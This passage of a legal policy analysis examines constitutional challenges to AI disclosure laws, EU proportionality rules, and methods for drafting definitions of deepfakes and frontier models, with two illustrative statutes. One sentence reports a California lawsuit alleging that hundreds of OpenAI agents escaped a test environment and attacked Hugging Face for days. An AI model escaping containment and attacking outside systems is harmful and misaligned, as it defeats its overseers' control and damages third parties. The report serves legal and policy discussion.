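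*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the reach of *Zauderer*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to tell clients that they had no medical licence. The Court found this notice too burdensome even under *Zauderer*, since the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice could drown out a centre's own message.

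A case closer to AI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit considered a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company that explains what it counts as hate speech takes a position on a contested question, and it held that the reporting duty was probably unconstitutional. Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had upheld an injunction blocking a requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content.

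Developers would cite both decisions against SB 53. A model's release date and supported languages are plainly facts about a product, but a summary of the model's catastrophic risks requires judgement, and experts disagree about those risks. A court would probably still treat the summary more leniently than a report on hate speech, because it concerns what the product can do rather than which opinions the company tolerates. But the duty to disclose this summary looks more open to challenge than SB 53's other disclosure duties.

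Climate disclosure law is a partial parallel. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block two California laws, one requiring companies to report their emissions and the other their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk law during an appeal but not the emissions law. That is consistent with the court having more doubt about requiring companies to assess risks than about requiring them to report figures, though such an order is not a ruling on the merits.

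### The training-data case

The most advanced lawsuit over a disclosure duty for AI developers is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI contends that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

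Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and to be no more extensive than necessary. He declined to use *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has mostly applied to misleading advertisements.

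Bernal may have been stricter than necessary, since the Ninth Circuit held in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) that *Zauderer* can cover disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. Even so, his decision is a smaller victory for California than the blog's headline suggests. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win under *Central Hudson*, and held only that the company had not yet shown this to be likely.

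*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California answers that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) summarises a brief from the institute, a free speech organisation, which favours relaxed review for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

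AB 2013's definition of a developer has no size threshold and includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, even for free, so it could cover a student who fine-tunes an open model. That breadth might matter if a court must decide whether the law is more extensive than necessary. But xAI challenged the law only as it applies to xAI, so the burden on a student does little to help xAI's case.

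### Duties to test and secure

A duty to guard weights against theft, or to test a model before release, regulates conduct. A court would probably ask only whether the duty is rationally related to a legitimate aim, a test that most economic laws pass. Covering too little hardly counts against such a law. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld strict rules for opticians that exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time. A compute threshold that misses some dangerous models should be upheld for the same reason.

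If xAI's Colorado theory is right and building a model is expression, compulsory tests burden speech and need a stronger justification. The objection is strongest against a law that forbids release until officials approve, as the MONITOR Act would. For speech, that is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. A Ninth Circuit panel struck down a licensing rule for encryption source code on this ground in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but the court later withdrew the opinion, so it isn't a precedent. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and go promptly to court if they wanted to stop a film. If judges decided that weights are speech, an AI licensing law with similar safeguards would be easier to defend than one without them.

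### Vagueness in business regulation

In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers complained that it couldn't tell which items the ordinance covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance on its face. It said vagueness rules are looser for businesses because economic regulation often has a narrower subject, and because companies can be expected to read the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more imprecision when a law has a knowledge requirement or carries civil penalties, and less when it threatens free speech.

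Most frontier developers fit that description of a business, and the 10^26-operation threshold is not vague, though people dispute what to count. SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" is more open to a vagueness challenge, but a court would probably uphold it in a planning duty with civil penalties. The same phrase would be much more vulnerable in a law that made it a crime to release a dangerous model.

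Bernal took a similar approach to AB 2013. He reasoned that the list of topics after "high-level summary" helps clarify the phrase, which may be unclear by itself, and that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He held only that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on vagueness, and accepted that later evidence might change the result. But the list of topics is not exhaustive, and Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the appeal hearing where the power to demand information ends.

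### Lawsuits and attempts to displace state law

| Law | Challenger | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | xAI | In force; Ninth Circuit appeal argued in November 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | xAI and the US Justice Department | Enforcement paused by agreement in April 2026, without a ruling on the claims |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | xAI, with Justice Department support | On hold since October 2026 during an appeal |
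| California SB 53 | None known | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | None known | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that hundreds of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption. A court can apply either law without defining a frontier model, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, which may require a definition.

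Proskauer (2026) says the Trump administration's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify "onerous" state laws for a Justice Department task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Baker Botts notes that creating the task force did not change companies' obligations under state law. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court to find a conflict with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress to pass a statute.

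Colorado was the task force's first target. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain the Justice Department's argument that the Act violates equal protection because it makes developers discriminate and also lets them discriminate to promote diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not concern race or sex.

xAI also claims that Colorado burdens trade between states. Such claims became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected one in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, over a California law on how farmers in other states keep pigs. The stay leaves all these questions open. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that it protects against penalties for violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request. Legislators were then drafting a replacement law,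 and Rocky Mountain Voice reported that xAI would have 28 days to make that request after the state finished its rules.

Congress could displace state laws much more directly. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Courts would have to interpret that phrase too. It plainly covers a duty to test models during training, but it is less clear whether it covers a duty to report an accident after release. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning.

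### Legal certainty and proportionality in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both expression and the freedom to run a business, and EU courts test limits on either for proportionality rather than applying American tiers of scrutiny. Judges ask whether a measure suits its aim, whether a less burdensome one would work as well, and whether the burden it imposes is excessive. In complex economic matters, they usually intervene only if the legislature's choice was manifestly inappropriate. The principle of legal certainty allows a law to use general terms if a careful company can understand them with advice.

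A developer can no longer challenge the AI Act directly, because the deadline was about two months after publication. If the European Commission designated a developer's model as posing systemic risk, the developer could challenge that decision and argue in the same case that the Act's definition is invalid.

The closest precedent is a case about the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Zalando, a fashion retailer, argued that this threshold and the method of counting users breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the challenge in September 2025. Zalando could not show which of its 83 million visitors had seen other sellers' goods, so the Commission could count them all.

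By analogy with Zalando's case, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would probably survive a court challenge. The Act gives a developer more protection than Zalando had, because a provider above the threshold can try to prove that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is easier to challenge for lack of legal certainty, because the Act lists seven criteria without assigning them weights.

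The rules for counting training compute may be the weakest point. A week after the Zalando ruling, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok. It did so because the Commission had set its method of counting users in the fee decisions, when the law required a delegated act. The Commission's rules for counting compute are in guidelines, which don't bind the courts. A developer that crossed the 10^25 threshold only because the guidelines include synthetic data could argue that these rules also needed a delegated act. The Commission would reply that the guidelines only interpret the AI Act, and a court could arrive at the same count by interpreting the Act itself.

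## How to draft and test a definition

Drafters can look for most of these weaknesses before a court does. The published advice on how to do it is scattered and sometimes contradictory. Some comes from researchers who advise on frontier AI, and some from campaigners who write model bills, ready-made texts that legislators can introduce as their own. Together it suggests eight steps:

1. Name the harm.
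2. Choose the duty.
3. Choose who must comply.
4. Pick the fewest elements that separate the cases the law should cover from the rest.
5. Check every borrowed term.
6. Write test cases.
7. Attack the text from both sides.
8. Decide what may be updated, and by whom.

### Harm, duty and who must comply

A drafter who names the harm first may find that the bill doesn't need to define AI. Aspen Digital's handbook gives the example of early US telecommunications law, which Congress wrote around voice calls on dedicated circuits, so data networks that send information in packets were later hard to classify. The handbook recommends the "dual-use foundation model" definition from Executive Order 14110 for laws on weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI, but advises against it for laws on privacy, consumer protection or discrimination at work.

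*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, applies the same idea to thresholds. A threshold can measure the developer (number of employees), the computing power used to train the model, the model itself (test results) or its impact (number of commercial users). By default, legislators should pick the kind that fits their aim. For example, number of employees or revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse.

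The working group also asks when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The timing limits which duties the law can impose. For example, a developer can't follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after release that the law covers its model. Without outside checks, companies may decide for themselves that they are exempt. The group cites a New York rule that had little effect for this reason.

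In comments on the working group's draft, Arnold and Bernardo argued that compute is the best threshold for now because it is clear, measurable and verifiable. In its final report, the group was less confident that compute is verifiable, since outsiders can repeat a capability test but may be unable to see how many chips a developer used. Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had usually overestimated its models' compute, which supports the group's doubt. Compute can still serve as a first filter to determine who must run tests, and the results can determine what they must do next.

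Besides exemptions and lighter duties for some developers, Arnold and Bernardo suggest a procedure for lifting duties from a model that has proved harmless after months of use. Exemptions are legally riskier in a deepfake law because they favour particular speakers.

### Copied words

Legislators seldom write definitions from scratch. Adams and colleagues trace nearly all legal definitions of AI, enacted or proposed, to four originals. Drafters often reuse the wording for quite different purposes and omit the accompanying terms that limited it.

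The definition of artificial intelligence in the Hawaii Legislature's *Act 191* (2024) closely follows a 2020 federal law that predates the boom in generative AI. It describes a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" and doesn't mention generating pictures or sound, which is odd for a law on deepfakes. A court would probably have stretched "predictions" to cover an image generator. The federal text also refers to a system that can "formulate options", but Hawaii's version has "formulate opinions".

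Copying can also spread an outdated technique clause. The *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, from the US consumer group Public Citizen, covers media manipulated with "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology" to create a realistic but false image, recording or video. Hawaii's House Bill 1766 (Hawaii Legislature, 2024), a separate bill from the one that became Act 191, repeated this wording almost exactly.

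A later draft, the Hawaii Legislature's *HB1766 HD1* (2024), replaced the list of techniques with "by any means" but kept the "or" that followed. The definition then covered media manipulated "by any means or in a manner to create a realistic but false image". Read literally, it counted any manipulated picture as synthetic media, whether or not the picture was realistic or false, and only the bill's other elements limited the bill's scope.

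The main rule in Public Citizen's model law covers a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", but the exemption for satire refers to "materially deceptive audio or visual media", a term the law never defines. A court would probably treat the two terms as the same, but a satirist shouldn't have to depend on that.

Changing one word can alter a definition's scope. *Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024), a paper for Montana legislators, compares several states' wordings. Public Citizen's model law covers a fake that shows something that never happened *or* gives a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original. Washington's law uses "and" instead, so it requires both. A wholly generated video has no unaltered original, so a defendant could argue that it falls outside Washington's definition.

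Legally risky clauses spread in the same way. The clause on intent to injure a candidate's reputation, which apparently troubled the judge in Montana, is also in Public Citizen's model legislation. Advocates' slides on the Alaska Legislature's website list a similar intent among their "lessons learned".

For each borrowed term, a drafter should find the original definition, read the clauses around it and ask what duty it served. Minnesota's definition of "intimate part" made sense in a law on assault but caused problems when borrowed for a law on images.

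### Test cases and attacks

Test cases should include real incidents, because drafters tend to invent cases that fit their wording. A good example is the clip of JD Vance that ended just before he added "but not me". Public Citizen's wording probably covers the clip if the poster meant to deceive voters, since the cut changes the impression it gives, but Washington's probably does not, because Vance did say those words. An Indiana bill that Power quotes excluded alterations made to change a recording's length, so the poster could have claimed that exclusion.

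A short list of cases can also show that a definition is missing an element. *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, by the Utah senator Balderree (2026), proposes a ban on media that meets four conditions: AI produced it, a reasonable person would believe it is real, the person depicted did not consent to it, and it is intended to injure a candidate or influence an election. Suppose a newspaper uses AI to illustrate a meeting that a candidate really had with a lobbyist, and hopes the story will affect the vote. The picture meets all four conditions even though the meeting happened, because none of them requires the media to be false. The proposal is only an outline, so the drafters of the bill could still add that requirement.

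Drafters attack the text by giving it to two groups of hostile readers. One looks for harmless people the text would make liable, and the other looks for ways to do the harm without falling under it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for such workarounds for frontier models in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They estimate that reusing an existing model, for instance by training a new one on its outputs, can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Running a model for 100 to 1,000 times longer than is most economical can usually make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute.

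Their remedies need testing as well. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because the gains they found became statistically significant at about that level. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 14%. The total is about 1.03 × 10^26, but their rule would exclude the fine-tuning and leave the model below 10^26. SB 53's simpler rule counts all fine-tuning, so it would put the model above 10^26.

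### Limits on updating

Congress can still expressly delegate definitions to agencies after *Loper Bright*, so Aspen Digital's introduction goes too far in claiming that legislators can no longer leave definitions to them. Arnold and Bernardo think that updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI law, but they recognise that companies fear surprises and legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its aim.

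They propose a purpose clause that limits future changes. The clause could, for example, let an agency add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. They also propose that the statute name a competent agency, list the evidence it must consider, and set regular review dates.

### First example: an election deepfake law

Hawaii's legislature passed Act 191 to protect its elections from deceptive media in general. The harm to name here is the narrower one that occurs when people believe a forged recording and it damages the person it shows.

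| Change to Act 191 | Harmless cases it removes | Harmful cases it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Any information" becomes a generated or altered image, audio recording or video | Typed jokes and invented quotations | Forged written statements |
| Distribution "by any means" becomes publication to the public or to more than 500 people | A picture sent to one friend | Fakes that spread through small private groups |
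| Recklessness about votes becomes knowledge that the scene is false and intent that people believe it | Open satire and honest mistakes | Careless sharing, and lies that the speaker can pass off as jokes |
| A risk of harm becomes actual damage to the reputation of the person shown | Speech that merely might affect votes | Fakes that flatter the person shown |
| Only the person shown may sue | Lawsuits by political opponents | Fakes whose victim can't afford a lawyer |
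| Damages replace criminal penalties and compulsory labels | Jokes that a label would spoil | Fakes by people with no money to pay |

The following text is an illustration, not a bill ready to enact:

> A person is liable for damages if they publish a generated or altered image, audio recording or video that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something, if they know it is false and intend others to believe it, and if it damages the reputation of the person shown. To publish means to make available to the public or to send to more than 500 people. Only the person shown may sue. If that person is a candidate in an election less than 60 days away, a court must rule within three days on whether the recording is false.

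The draft's only requirement about technique is "generated or altered", so it covers the hand-edited photo of the mayor taking a bribe. It also drops Act 191's references to candidates and ballot questions from the main rule. This extends the law beyond elections, but the law no longer singles out political speech, and its remaining elements resemble those of defamation. Broadcasters need no exemption because a station isn't liable for airing a fake unknowingly.

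The draft doesn't cover the mock Harris advertisement unless Harris can prove that its maker wanted people to believe it. The Hawaii lawsuit raises a harder case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii recorded that Dawn O'Brien also wanted to post an AI-generated picture of President Trump endorsing Governor Green, whom she opposes. If someone published that picture as genuine, Green might lose votes, but he couldn't sue under the draft, because the person it falsely shows is Trump.

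The cloned Biden calls before the New Hampshire primary would probably not be covered either, since urging people to stay home hardly damages Biden's reputation. The States Project's *Ensure Voters Get Accurate Information* offers a model bill for that kind of harm. It bans knowingly spreading false information about the time, place or manner of an election, and bans deceptive digital content that impersonates official election communications. A call in a candidate's voice that only advises people not to vote might fall outside both bans. Hawaii's existing ban on false voting information also covers false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, so legislators there should check what that law leaves out before adding another.

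Free speech advocates would ask what the redraft adds, since Hawaii conceded in court that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation. The redraft's main addition is the three-day ruling. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision against Hawaii as a victory for satire. A critic who agrees might object that the redraft makes judges settle political disputes in a hurry, and that a satirist would still have to pay a lawyer to show that she was joking.

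Supporters of tougher laws would call the redraft too weak, because it does almost nothing about fakes that appear on the last evening of a campaign. They might prefer to require labels. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* reports that most lawmakers chose this approach and that no federal court had yet blocked it, but a judge has since blocked Montana's labeling requirement. The institute also describes a Maryland bill that adds deceptive synthetic media to the definition of fraud, which it considers thoughtful but still problematic as drafted.

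### Second example: a frontier model law

The harm here is that a model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack or a major cyberattack. The duties are to test for those abilities and, if a model has them, to file a safety plan. This text is also only an illustration:

> (1) Before releasing a general-purpose AI model, a developer must run the listed tests on it with its safeguards off if the developer used more than 10^25 operations of training compute on it, or if the developer and its affiliates have spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI in the past 36 months.
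>
> (2) If a general-purpose model passes a listed test with its safeguards off, whoever developed or modified it must file a safety plan before releasing it, or within 30 days of learning the result if the model is already public.
>
> (3) Training compute includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of any of the developer's own models that generated that data.

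Compute and spending determine which developers must test for dangerous capabilities, and the test results determine what happens next. A developer above either threshold therefore can't avoid the rules by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger was meant to fix that weakness. "General-purpose" means able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The EU's definition adds "competently", but Adams and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines don't explain how well a model must perform, so the draft leaves the word out. Like Tsalidis's model bill, the draft excludes models designed and deployed for a single well-defined task, such as a large company's translation model.

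All six models below are invented. The compute column lists how much compute each developer used, and "passes" means the model has the dangerous ability.

| Model | Compute | Developer's spending over 36 months | Must the developer test? | Passes a listed test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's flagship | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes, on both grounds | Yes | Safety plan |
| The same company's efficient model | 6 × 10^24 | $20 billion | Yes, because of spending | Yes | Safety plan |
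| Start-up's disappointing model | 2 × 10^25 | $60 million | Yes, because of compute | No | Tests only |
| Small firm's model, trained on the flagship's answers | 3 × 10^23 | $5 million | No | Yes | Safety plan, once somebody tests it |
| Hobbyist's copy of an open-weight model, with safeguards removed | 10^20 | $500 | No | Yes | Safety plan, once somebody tests it |
| University's specialised virus-design model | 5 × 10^23 | $3 million | No | Outside the tests | Not covered |

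SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would include only the flagship. The draft improves on this by including the efficient model, but it would also require the start-up to test a harmless model.

The small firm's model is the most serious gap, because the firm has no duty to test it. Pistillo and Villalobos would multiply the firm's total by up to about ten to account for the compute that such reuse saves, but that would raise it only to 3 × 10^24, still below the threshold. A regulator could buy access to popular small models and test them, though it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The hobbyist will probably ignore the law. But if the law covered the original developer, that developer had to test the open-weight model with safeguards off, so the regulator should already know what the altered copy can do.

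Developers can also evade a definition through the way they run the tests. A model that gets only a minute for each task may fail tests that it would pass if it had a day. The regulator should therefore require developers to give the model at least as much running time in tests as a paying customer could buy.

The regulator could raise or lower the 10^25 figure once a year, with six months' notice, and replace tests that no longer distinguish between models. A purpose clause would let it use both powers only to address the two harms named at the start. The legislature would keep control of the spending threshold, the meaning of "general-purpose" and the duties.

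Developers would object that testing without safeguards treats a well-protected model as if it were dangerous, and that the regulator could expand the law by listing easier tests. Small companies would add that many of the models Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^25 operations will be harmless, so their developers would pay to test them and find no danger.

People most worried about catastrophe would object that filing a plan doesn't stop a release. They would also want the law to cover the virus-design model, perhaps by using the Executive Order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. That threshold would cover the model, but also many harmless ones that scientists use to study proteins.
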